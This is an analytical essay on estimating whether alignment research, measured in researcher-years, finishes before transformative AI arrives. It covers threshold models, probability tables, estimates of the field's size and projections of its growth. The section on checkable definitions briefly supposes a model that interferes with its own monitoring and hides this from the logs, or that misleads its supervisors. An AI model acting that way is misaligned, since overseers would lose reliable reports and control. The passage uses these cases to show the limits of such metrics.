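# Estimating the chance that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives

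## The comparison between work remaining and time remaining

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Many alignment researchers think the methods should be ready before anyone builds transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows how much work remains or when such AI will arrive, but we can still estimate the chance of finishing in time by writing down how uncertain each quantity is and combining the two uncertainties. Engineers do much the same when they estimate the chance that an unknown load will exceed the unknown strength of a beam.

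### Terms and units

Researchers define alignment in several ways. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that not all definitions in use are compatible. A common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists largely cannot tell what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most capable systems have, so in practice much current research aims only at systems that behave as intended.

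In the calculation that follows, alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. A method that works on a chatbot whose answers a person can check may fail when no person can check the system's work. Someone who leaves out the more capable systems will therefore probably estimate that much less work is required.

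Transformative AI is the usual name for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term this way for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. He meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Bengio and colleagues define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

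Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition took it to mean a much smaller change than intended. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

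The arrival date, T, is the number of years from now until the chosen milestone, and a timeline distribution is a probability distribution over T. Public statements about AI timelines often don't give a full distribution. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years; in December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. Neither range comes with a probability, so a reader cannot tell how surprised Hassabis would be if AGI took fifteen years. Open Philanthropy's 2016 claim, which Muehlhauser repeats, was more useful because it gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. That is one point on a timeline distribution, which gives such a probability for every date.

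Forecasters also choose different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had earlier given this a 50% chance before 2029. In November 2026 the whole group thought it likely to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither forecast is about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which could come later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about AGI. Surveys like this show how much answers vary between people, which is different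 from how uncertain each person is. Someone who wants a timeline distribution has to decide how to get from one to the other.

A researcher-year is one person working full time on alignment for one year, or two people working half time. The size of the field is usually given in full-time equivalents, each of which adds one researcher-year per year. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The field would add 600 researcher-years a year if all the technical staff worked on alignment, but some work on neighbouring subjects such as security, and other people do relevant work outside the organisations on McAleese's list. The unit is also crude because it counts a year of a beginner's work the same as a year of the best researcher's.

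### When alignment is finished in time

Let E(t) stand for cumulative effort: all the researcher-years that people will have spent on alignment, from the beginning of the field up to a date t years from now. Let D stand for the required effort, or difficulty, which is the cumulative effort at which alignment would count as finished. Alignment is then finished in time if

E(T) ≥ D,

that is, if cumulative effort at the arrival date is at least the required effort. Subtracting the effort already spent from both sides gives the same condition in terms of what is left: the researcher-years that people add between now and the arrival date must at least equal the researcher-years that remain. The work is in researcher-years and the deadline is in years, so a forecast of how fast the field grows has to connect them.

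The single threshold D comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, people solve a problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before that. D is fairly easy to estimate for some undertakings, such as his example of giving every child a laptop. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, nobody can estimate it even to within a factor of ten. His examples of these harder-to-estimate problems include writing down a concrete description of human values, which is closely related to alignment.

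Cotton-Barratt grants that a fixed threshold is a simplification, because resources differ in quality and researchers may be lucky or unlucky. Another problem for alignment is that the threshold counts 99,000 of a required 100,000 researcher-years as the same failure as 10,000. Failing to finish in time would not necessarily be a catastrophe, because partly finished methods might be good enough for the first systems, or developers might hold those systems back. Finishing in time would not guarantee a good outcome either, since developers would still have to use the methods.

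### Why two best guesses are not enough

As an invented example, suppose someone considers only two arrival dates and two levels of difficulty. A late arrival has a 60% probability and would leave time for cumulative effort to reach 100,000 researcher-years. An early arrival has a 40% probability and would leave time for only 20,000. The research has a 60% probability of requiring 50,000 researcher-years and a 40% probability of requiring 500,000. If difficulty is independent of arrival date, the probability of each combination is the probability of that date multiplied by the probability of that difficulty.

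| | Difficulty 50,000 (60%) | Difficulty 500,000 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival, effort 100,000 (60%) | Finished: 36% | Not finished: 24% |
| Early arrival, effort 20,000 (40%) | Not finished: 24% | Not finished: 16% |

Alignment is finished in time in only one of the four cells, where arrival is late and the difficulty is 50,000. That cell has a probability of 36%, so failure is more likely than success. Late arrival and a difficulty of 50,000 are each the most likely value, so someone who compared only those best guesses would wrongly expect success, because 100,000 exceeds 50,000.

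Comparing averages gives the opposite result, that the research will not finish in time, because the average effort at arrival is 68,000 researcher-years and the average difficulty is 230,000. Using averages does not fix the method, since this comparison also does not show the 36%.

A second person might hold the same views but put the less likely difficulty at 15,000 instead of 500,000. Alignment is then finished in three of the four cells, all except early arrival with a difficulty of 50,000, and the chance of finishing in time is 76%. The two people agree on the most likely date and the most likely difficulty, and their estimates differ by 40 percentage points solely because they disagree about the less likely difficulty. With more dates and difficulties, the chance is still the sum of the probabilities of the cells in which E(T) ≥ D.

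### Who has tried this

Few attempts have been published, and they cover different parts of the problem. Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project offers general models of the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty with given resources, but does not apply them to an AI deadline. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines the probability that AGI arrives at each date with the probability of success if it arrives then, though its subject is how fast funders should spend. In 2026, Roger Dearnaley estimated how many researcher-years people had spent on alignment, guessed what fraction of the whole that was, and projected it five years ahead.

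### The illustrative case

A fixed set of numbers makes the later steps easier to follow. The ones below are for teaching, and they are not a forecast.

- People have already spent 10,000 researcher-years on alignment.
- Cumulative effort grows by 20% a year.
- The difficulty is log-uniform between 10,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years.
- Transformative AI arrives in 3 years with probability 25%, in 8 years with probability 50%, and in 25 years with probability 25%.

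The 10,000 is a round figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. If cumulative effort grows 20% a year, it will be 10,000 × 1.2ᵗ after t years, or about 24,900 after five. The field would then do roughly one and a half times as much work in the next five years as in its whole history so far. The growth rate has some basis in data, since McAleese found that the number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. But he measured the number of people working, while the 20% applies to the total work they have accumulated, and the two rates match only if the field has grown steadily for a long time.

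Log-uniform means that every doubling within the range has the same probability, here about 15%. The difficulty is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 as between 400,000 and 800,000, and it is equally likely to be above or below 100,000. The lower limit is the effort already spent, since that has not been enough to finish alignment.

The range in the illustrative case is rather narrow by Cotton-Barratt's standard, even though it spans a factor of 100. He suggests treating a problem's order of magnitude as unknown when no tenfold range of difficulty has a probability above 30%. Here, the range from 10,000 to 100,000 alone has a probability of 50%. To meet his standard, a log-uniform distribution would have to span a factor of about 2,000.

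In this case, the middle difficulty estimate is 100,000 researcher-years, which would take about 12.6 years to reach at 20% growth. The middle arrival date is 8 years away, so on these best guesses alignment research finishes more than four years late. As in the two-by-two example, this comparison does not determine the probability of finishing in time.

### What the reader has to supply

Anyone who wants an answer of their own can replace these numbers. The full calculation asks for the following, in this order:

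1. A standard for "finished", precise enough that it makes sense to put a probability on the effort needed to reach it.
2. The researcher-years that people have spent so far, and the rate at which the total will grow.
3. An allowance for alignment work that AI systems do, converted into researcher-years.
4. A judgement of how much of the problem researchers have already solved, which helps to locate the difficulty.
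5. A probability distribution for the difficulty, with a shape as well as a range.
6. A separate probability that alignment needs no further work, and another that nobody can achieve it with any amount of work. The illustrative case sets both to zero.
7. A milestone, and a timeline distribution for its arrival.
8. A view on whether difficulty and arrival date are connected. If the kind of AI that arrives early is also the kind that is easier to align, or harder, one can no longer simply multiply the probabilities as in the table above.

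## What counts as finished, and whether difficulty can carry a probability

The condition E(T) ≥ D assumes that alignment research would be finished after some total number of researcher-years, D, even if nobody knows what that number is. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that such a number exists. If they are right, a probability distribution over D may not describe anything.

### The threshold as a simplification

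In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt limits the threshold model to one-off problems, typically problems of knowledge, which may be enormously hard to solve the first time and trivial the second. He contrasts these with engineering jobs that repeat a known task many times. He did not expect luck or the uneven quality of resources to change the estimates much. But when a reader asked whether it was realistic to model technical progress as simply success or failure, he agreed that it sometimes is not.

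Even if alignment research ends with one sudden discovery, the estimated chance that it is finished rises smoothly as effort grows, because nobody knows how much effort it will take to reach that threshold. In the illustrative case, the chance reaches about 35% at 50,000 researcher-years.

Alignment probably fits this model only in part. Some of it may be a question with an answer, but some may be more like aviation safety, where engineers keep adding precautions and fixing faults, and no amount of work finishes the job.

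### The rocket objection

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has suggested that "solving the alignment problem" may be an unclear way to describe the goal. He compared it to asking whether engineers will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the moon. The goal is for the rocket to get there, and there is no separate problem to solve beforehand. He was also unsure whether to focus on the first AGI, and suggested it might be better to ask what proportion of AI-controlled resources ends up serving human purposes, which is a matter of degree.

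D can be defined as the smallest amount of research after which a launch would succeed, but only if the research determines the outcome. If the same research could lead to success or failure, depending on luck and on how carefully the builders use it, then more research raises the chance of success, but there is no point at which the research is finished.

Cook and Corlouer's model has no finishing line. Instead, the chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year rises along an S-shaped curve as "preparedness" grows. Preparedness combines two stocks: research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models, and influence over how AI is developed. Users must still define "success", for example as the absence of an existential catastrophe or as an AGI aligned with human values. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the model leaves out results between success and failure,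 whereas Shlegeris's proportion of resources could take many values in between.

For a single launch, a smooth curve and an unknown threshold give the same answer. If 50,000 researcher-years would give a 35% chance of success, with everything else held fixed, we can equally say there is a 35% chance that D is 50,000 or less. The two descriptions give different answers when there is more than one launch. Suppose two companies each build a dangerous system when the chance of success is 50%. If the only uncertainty is where the threshold lies, both systems are safe or neither is, so the chance that both are safe is 50%. If the launches succeed or fail independently, that chance is 25%. Shlegeris's objection therefore doesn't rule out calculating the chance that E(T) ≥ D, as long as the result is applied to a single launch.

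A decision to build AI need not wait until alignment research is finished. In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) models when to develop superintelligence, considering the interests of particular people and accounting for safety progress. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Many people would reject that conclusion, but it shows that the chance of finishing in time and the best time to launch are separate questions.

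### Why the required effort may have no single value

People mean very different things by "finished". Some mean only that developers can use their next model safely, while others mean that developers can hand alignment research over to AI systems and trust the results, or that they can build safe superintelligence. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents (ones vastly better than people at almost any cognitive task), can safely draw on the agents' main useful capabilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that nobody intended to seek power become the dominant actors on the planet.

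He distinguishes this from avoiding the problem by not building superintelligent agents at all, as everyone is doing now. It also differs from "handling" the problem, where people build the agents but can use them safely only in restricted ways, such as for mathematics research. Avoiding the problem can depend mainly on a decision not to build, so it may not require any particular number of researcher-years.

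Carlsmith's definition is weaker than several others in use. It does not require methods that would work on the most powerful AI possible or let a developer keep up with its least cautious competitor. It also does not require safety to last or an AI to share human values completely. It is compatible with an imminent loss of control, because one company might solve the problem while another company's AI is already loose. Carlsmith also sees a case for aiming at an earlier milestone, which is getting safe help from AIs that fall short of superintelligence but could still greatly improve the prospects for safety. An estimate of 20,000 researcher-years for D at that milestone does not contradict an estimate of 1,000,000 for safety at every level of capability.

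People also disagree about which work counts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the term often differ over what they are trying to align and what properties it should have. Under one definition it describes, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and aligning it amounts to making it better at its tasks. Much ordinary product development would then count as alignment research. This would change both D and the effort already spent, so it isn't safe to combine an estimate of one that uses this definition with an estimate of the other that doesn't.

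The required effort also depends on which kind of AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. The late arrival in the illustrative case is 25 years away. If all 10,000 researcher-years spent so far had gone into language models, this guess would leave the equivalent of only 100 to 3,000 by then. For research in general, Cook chose a slower loss of about 3% a year, which would leave a little under half after 25 years. He says he spent at least five minutes on each estimate, and sometimes no more, so the figures are only a rough guide to how large the effect might be.

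A missing conceptual breakthrough is harder to fit in, because researcher-years may be unable to buy it. A thousand people working for one year and ten people working for a hundred years both supply 1,000 researcher-years, but they may not be equally likely to have the idea that everything else waits for. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question can carry nearly all of a problem's difficulty, in which case progress on the others helps very little. Cook and Corlouer allow for a field in which progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. (Some alignment researchers expect this and compare alignment to the unsolved mathematical question of whether P equals NP.)

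If researchers must complete a chain of steps one after another, finishing in time requires both E(T) ≥ D and T ≥ L, where L is the shortest time in which the chain could be completed, however many people worked on it. In the illustrative case, if L were 10 years, alignment could be finished in time only if transformative AI took 25 years to arrive. The chance of that is 25%, so the chance of finishing in time could not be higher, even if D were very small. If the breakthrough depends on one unusual person having one unusual thought, L is as hard to estimate as D was.

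### Fixing a definition or conditioning on a design

A definition that somebody could check would fix the vagueness of "finished". For example, alignment might count as finished when a developer's logs show a full year of use in which no model interfered with its own monitoring. It makes sense to put a probability on that. The developer should also choose the definition beforehand. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that people who judge alignment by its consequences can work out afterwards what the system was "supposed" to do, and that they have no clear point at which to stop waiting for consequences.

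A system can meet a checkable standard without being safe. For example, a model that had learned to keep its interference out of the logs would pass a standard based on those logs. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, and a definition of "finished" can have the same gap. It is easier to judge whether a precisely stated theorem has been proved, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. In many other fields, finding a criterion that reliable is a central part of the difficulty.

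A forecaster who uses a checkable definition therefore also needs to estimate the probability that systems which meet it are safe. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers meet the standard in time, and a 70% chance that systems which meet it are safe. The chance of both is 42%. Fixing the definition makes D meaningful, but it moves part of the original uncertainty into the second probability.

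The dependence on AI design is easier to deal with, at least in principle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI that arrives has a 70% chance of descending from today's language models and a 30% chance of having some other design. If the chance of finishing in time is 50% for language models and 10% for other designs, the overall chance is the weighted average, 38%. Averaging is legitimate here because one of these designs will arrive first and people will find out which. The 10% is the weakest estimate because it covers designs that nobody has described yet. Design may also affect the arrival date, which a later section covers.

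### What happens when someone averages definitions

The different meanings of "finished" should not be treated in the same way as the different designs. As an illustration, three definitions have invented median difficulties of 20,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. For simplicity, each difficulty is log-uniform with a minimum of 10,000 researcher-years, the amount already spent, and the relevant AI arrives in exactly five years, when cumulative effort will be about 24,900 researcher-years.

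| Definition of "finished" | Range of difficulty | Median | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use of the next model | 10,000 to 40,000 | 20,000 | 66% |
| Safe hand-over of research to AI | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
| Safe superintelligence | 10,000 to 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |

Someone who weighted the three definitions equally would report a 32% chance of finishing in time, but it is hard to say what event that is the probability of. It is too low if finishing means using the next model safely and too high under the other two definitions, and nothing that happens in the next five years could show whether it was a good forecast of "alignment".

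It is a mistake to average over the definitions as if they were competing hypotheses, because that requires exactly one of them to be true. All three rows can be true together. For example, the next model might need 20,000 researcher-years and superintelligence 1,000,000. Three people who agreed about every fact in the table would still give three answers if each had a different definition in mind. They would have to ask one another what they meant, because further research on AI would not reconcile their answers.

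The combined distribution has a median of about 46,000 researcher-years and gives a one-in-six chance that the difficulty is above 1,000,000. All of the probability above 1,000,000 comes from the superintelligence row, so it is irrelevant to the question of handing research over to AI. A reader who saw only the combined distribution would naturally mistake this heavy tail for uncertainty about a single quantity, the difficulty of alignment.

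It is better to report all three answers. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper about river rehabilitation, similarly suggests that large differences between experts' judgements may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse the effect of each judgement separately instead of combining them. For alignment, separate answers also make it possible to match each definition with its own deadline. The research needed to use the next model safely has to finish before that model arrives, which may be years before anyone builds superintelligence. The drawback is that a decision-maker who wanted one number gets three and has to decide which matters.

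### Whether imprecise probabilities help

Even with a fixed definition, a forecaster may feel that no exact probability is justified. Philosophers have developed imprecise probabilities for this situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main approach, which represents a person's belief by a set of probability functions instead of one, like a committee whose members have different opinions.

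The standard example of an "ambiguous" bet is a bet on drawing a blue marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. "Ambiguous" here means that the probability is unknown, since it could be anything from zero to two thirds. Everyone understands what counts as a blue marble, but people may not have agreed on what would count as finishing alignment research, and a set of probabilities does not help with that.

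A range of probabilities can help once forecasters have agreed on what counts as finished. Suppose a forecaster uses the hand-over definition but cannot choose an upper limit for the difficulty anywhere between 200,000 and 5,000,000 researcher-years. With the same five years available, the chance of finishing is 30% under the lowest limit and 15% under the highest. "Between 15% and 30%" then describes the forecaster's view more faithfully than 20%. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that it can be rational to make no definite probability judgement when any number would be arbitrary. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that a single number is enough if one also considers how easily new evidence would change it. For this calculation, the choice between a range and a single number makes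 little practical difference as long as the forecaster shows how the upper limit affects the result.

The same literature gives another reason to be careful about averaging, even between people who share a definition. Suppose one expert gives a late arrival and a low difficulty a probability of one third each, another gives them two thirds each, and both consider the two events independent. The probability of both events is then 1/9 for the first expert and 4/9 for the second, which average to about 28%. But the experts' average probability for each event is 50%, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 25%. The averages therefore imply a correlation between difficulty and arrival date that both experts reject. Running the whole calculation for each expert and reporting both results avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests this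 approach, since it says that combining a group's opinions does not adequately represent its disagreement.

### A test for a definition

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, requires a question to be well defined before anyone expresses uncertainty about it. It must be possible, at least in principle, to determine the true answer. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University uses a "clairvoyant test" for the same purpose, including for probabilities that only express a person's degree of belief. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including facts about the future, could answer it without asking what it means.

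The clairvoyant could not say at what point alignment is "solved". She would want to know which AI systems the question is about, which kinds of behaviour count as failure, and how rare failures have to be over what period. A definition that comes much closer to passing the test is that researchers have finished when a leading developer could let AI systems built like today's language models run all of its alignment research for a year, without any of them misleading their supervisors about a result or using access the supervisors had not granted. The clairvoyant would still want to know which developers count as leading. People might never be able to check the answer, but the test does not require that.

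The definition uses "could" because AI may arrive before the research is finished. In that case, D is the effort that would have been enough had the work continued, so the clairvoyant also has to know about something that never happened. The definition therefore names a type of AI, so that she doesn't have to ask what the researchers were supposed to be working on.

People without a clairvoyant can get some of the benefit by writing short descriptions of half a dozen possible outcomes and asking two colleagues, separately, to mark each one as finished or unfinished. One description might be of a company that uses superintelligent agents safely, but only for mathematics and only in a sealed building. Carlsmith would say this company had handled the problem without solving it, but a colleague might reasonably call the work finished. When the two colleagues disagree, they should look for a further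 fact that would settle it. If they find one, their disagreement belongs in the distribution for D. Otherwise, they need to change the definition before anyone estimates the difficulty.

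## Counting past research effort and projecting its growth

Nobody kept a record of alignment work as the field grew, so any estimate of past effort has to rely on lists of organisations and guesses about who worked there.

### The headcount

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work, with a founding year and an estimate of full-time equivalents for each. Sixty-seven of them were active in 2025 and had 604 full-time equivalents between them.

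McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. At the large AI companies, he tried to count only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His figure for Google DeepMind was 30, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepts that he may be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time.

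McAleese estimated that the number of researchers grew by 21% a year by fitting an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year. He gave each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, so the curve reflects organisations opening and closing but not hiring within them. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in his data as far back as 2010. If most organisations started small, the early headcounts are too high and the true growth rate is above 21%. A reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this research then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

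Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his 2022 count, and inferred that he might now be undercounting by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his method for the early years. Only the added organisations are evidence that he is still missing people.

Multiplying each organisation's headcount by its age and adding up the results gives a total of roughly 3,000 researcher-years.

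### The wider tally

Roger Dearnaley wanted a broader total that included academics, government institutes and independent researchers. He counted anyone who spent more than a quarter of their time on safety or alignment in proportion to that time. He started from 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early book-length treatment of the problem. His estimates came from language models and varied widely.

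| Language model | Searched beyond McAleese's data? | Researcher-years | Midpoint (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Little or not at all | 3,500 to 7,900 | 5,300 |
| Claude 4.6 | Little or not at all | 3,800 to 12,600 | 6,900 |
| Claude Opus, first attempt | Yes | 4,500 to 12,000 | 7,300 |
| Claude Opus, second attempt | Yes | 5,300 to 8,700 | 6,800 |
| ChatGPT, first attempt | Yes | 9,000 to 23,000 | 14,400 |
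| ChatGPT, second attempt | Yes | 12,000 to 26,000 | 17,700 |

Dearnaley could not find a clear reason for the disagreement. Most of it came from the multiplier each model applied to McAleese's numbers to account for people he had left out. Dearnaley also added between 100 and 1,200 researcher-years for work on how language models learn, again estimated by language models. He then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, which gave a range of about 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years. The illustrative case uses 10,000, which is close to the range's geometric mean (its midpoint in multiplicative terms).

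Four of the six estimates have midpoints between 5,000 and 7,500, and the other two have midpoints above 14,000, so 10,000 is a compromise between two groups. The agreement within the lower group is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the estimates relied on McAleese's data and similar models may make similar mistakes.

### Checking the total against the number of people

A total and a growth rate together imply how many people are working now, and we can compare that number with McAleese's count. Suppose the number of researchers has always grown at a continuous rate g and is now f₀. It was then f₀e^(gs) at time s, where s is negative for past years. Adding up all the past years gives

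E(0) = f₀/g, so f₀ = g × E(0).

At 20% annual growth, a continuous rate of ln 1.2 or about 0.182, a total of 10,000 researcher-years implies that about 1,800 people are working now. McAleese counted 604 people in 2025, which would have become about 730 in 2026 at 21% growth, so the illustrative case assumes two and a half times as many. If he missed half of the field, the true number would be about 1,460. Part-time contributions from academics and company engineers might make up the difference, but only on a generous count.

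The bottom of Dearnaley's range, 3,600 researcher-years, implies about 660 people, which is close to McAleese's figure. The top, 27,000, implies about 4,900. The headcount data therefore fit the lower part of the range much better. If the field has been growing faster than 20% a year, the same number of people would have done less work in total. For example, 1,800 people after a long period of 30% growth would have done only about 7,000 researcher-years.

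An error in the estimate of past effort affects the chance of finishing in time when the total work required is estimated separately, such as by comparison with the labour that went into another large project. But someone who starts from the belief that researchers have done a tenth of the work will estimate that cumulative effort must grow tenfold, whether researchers have done 5,000 researcher-years or 20,000.

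### Projecting the total forward

Under steady growth, cumulative effort is E(t) = E(0)e^(gt), which is the 10,000 × 1.2ᵗ of the illustrative case.

The calculation changes when growth speeds up or slows down. Let g₀ be the old continuous rate and g₁ the new one. The field starts with g₀E(0) researchers, and after t years it has g₀E(0)e^(g₁t). Adding up the work they do between now and then, and including the work already done, gives

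E(t)/E(0) = 1 + (g₀/g₁)(e^(g₁t) − 1).

Dearnaley proposed raising the field's growth from about 20% to 50% a year, which would raise the continuous rate from ln 1.2, or about 0.182, to ln 1.5, or about 0.405. After five years, the field would have 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as many researchers as now. Cumulative research effort would be 1 + (0.182/0.405) × 6.6, or about 4, times what it is now, because most of the extra researchers would have joined too recently to have done much. At 20% growth, both headcount and cumulative effort would be about 2.5 times as large as now.

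After five years the total would be just under 40,000 researcher-years, not the 76,000 that comes from multiplying the initial total by 7.6. With the faster growth, the total would reach 100,000, the middle difficulty in the illustrative case, just before the middle arrival date, after about 7.5 years instead of 12.6.

The table starts from 10,000 researcher-years and about 1,800 researchers and shows the total at each of the three arrival dates.

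| Future growth in researchers | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 25 years | Researchers at work in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,500 | 24,600 | 55,600 | 1,800 |
| 10% a year | 16,300 | 31,900 | 198,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% a year | 17,300 | 43,000 | 954,000 | 174,000 |
| 50% a year | 20,700 | 121,000 | 114 million | 46 million |

If transformative AI arrives in three years, the growth rate hardly matters. Even at 50% a year, the field would do only a third more work in total than it would with no growth. Over 25 years, the growth rate determines almost the whole result, and it is also hardest to defend. Growth of 50% a year would produce an absurd 46 million alignment researchers, while 20% would produce 174,000. The lower figure is at least conceivable, since McAleese gives a figure of about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme, but Apollo had government funding and a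 political commitment to reach the moon. A forecaster who uses 20% for a late arrival is assuming that alignment will get similar support. It would be safer to let growth slow after about ten years and check how much the estimate changes.

### What limits growth

Money for AI safety is growing much faster than 20% a year. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, lists what each main funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November). The figures total about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another, and some of the money has yet to be spent. For example, the 2026 total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. The largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is its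 budget for catastrophic risks in general, not just AI.

Much of this pays for policy, security and training rather than alignment research. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is devoted to alignment. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million was available for about 60 projects. If we assume a researcher-year costs £150,000 including computing, this would fund about 180 researcher-years, or a tenth of the field's annual research effort in the illustrative case.

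Funding also depends on how well the AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen suspects that several major safety funders are heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%. Such a crash might also delay transformative AI, so the field could have more time but fewer researchers. The formula above would miss this because it treats growth as independent of the arrival date.

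More money does not produce experienced supervisors quickly. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, even at organisations with money to hire. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations hire almost nobody who needs much supervision. MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and as a training programme it has some stake in the subject. But the shortage is plausible, because fellowships in AI safety were on course to train more than 2,000 people in 2026, several times the number of researchers on McAleese's list.

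Supervision can limit growth, as a rough model with invented numbers shows. Suppose a newcomer takes six years to become able to supervise others, and each supervisor trains two people to that level in the same time. The number of supervisors then triples every six years, growing 20% a year. To sustain 50% growth, each supervisor would have to train about ten people in six years, or the training would have to be much shorter. A field might therefore manage 50% for a year or two by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, then fail to keep it up.

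Dearnaley is more optimistic. He points out that applications to the MATS fellowship rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024, apparently without a fall in quality, and that some technology start-ups grow by 50% or 100% a year for several years. But a start-up can often tell within months whether its new staff are building the right thing, whereas the people MATS Research interviewed said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

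### Why researcher-years do not simply add up

The projections so far treat every researcher-year as equal. This assumption becomes less accurate with faster growth, because beginners make up more of the field. After five years, at least 60% of researchers would have joined within that period at 20% growth, and at least 87% at 50% growth. These newcomers do all of the extra work that faster growth produces. If a newcomer's year is worth half of an established researcher's, the gain from moving to 50% growth falls from about 14,800 researcher-years over five years to about 7,400, before subtracting the time senior people spend on supervision.

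Some newcomers will be better than anyone now in the field. In most sciences, a few people produce a large share of the important results, and recruiting one of them could matter more than recruiting a hundred others. Growth could therefore be worth more or less than expected, and we can't tell which from a headcount.

Larger fields also tend to get less from each additional person, since people duplicate one another's work and take up the most promising ideas first. If yearly progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a 7.6-fold increase in researchers would yield about 2.8 times as much progress a year. (The square root is an example, and nobody has measured the right figure for alignment.)

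Obsolescence of past work matters less when the field grows fast, because so much of the total is recent. At a steady 20% a year, the last five years account for 60% of all the work ever done, so excluding everything older would reduce 10,000 researcher-years to about 6,000. Anyone who adjusts effort for obsolescence or quality has to measure the difficulty in the same adjusted units. Otherwise, E(T) ≥ D would compare useful researcher-years with ordinary ones.

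### Work that has to happen in sequence

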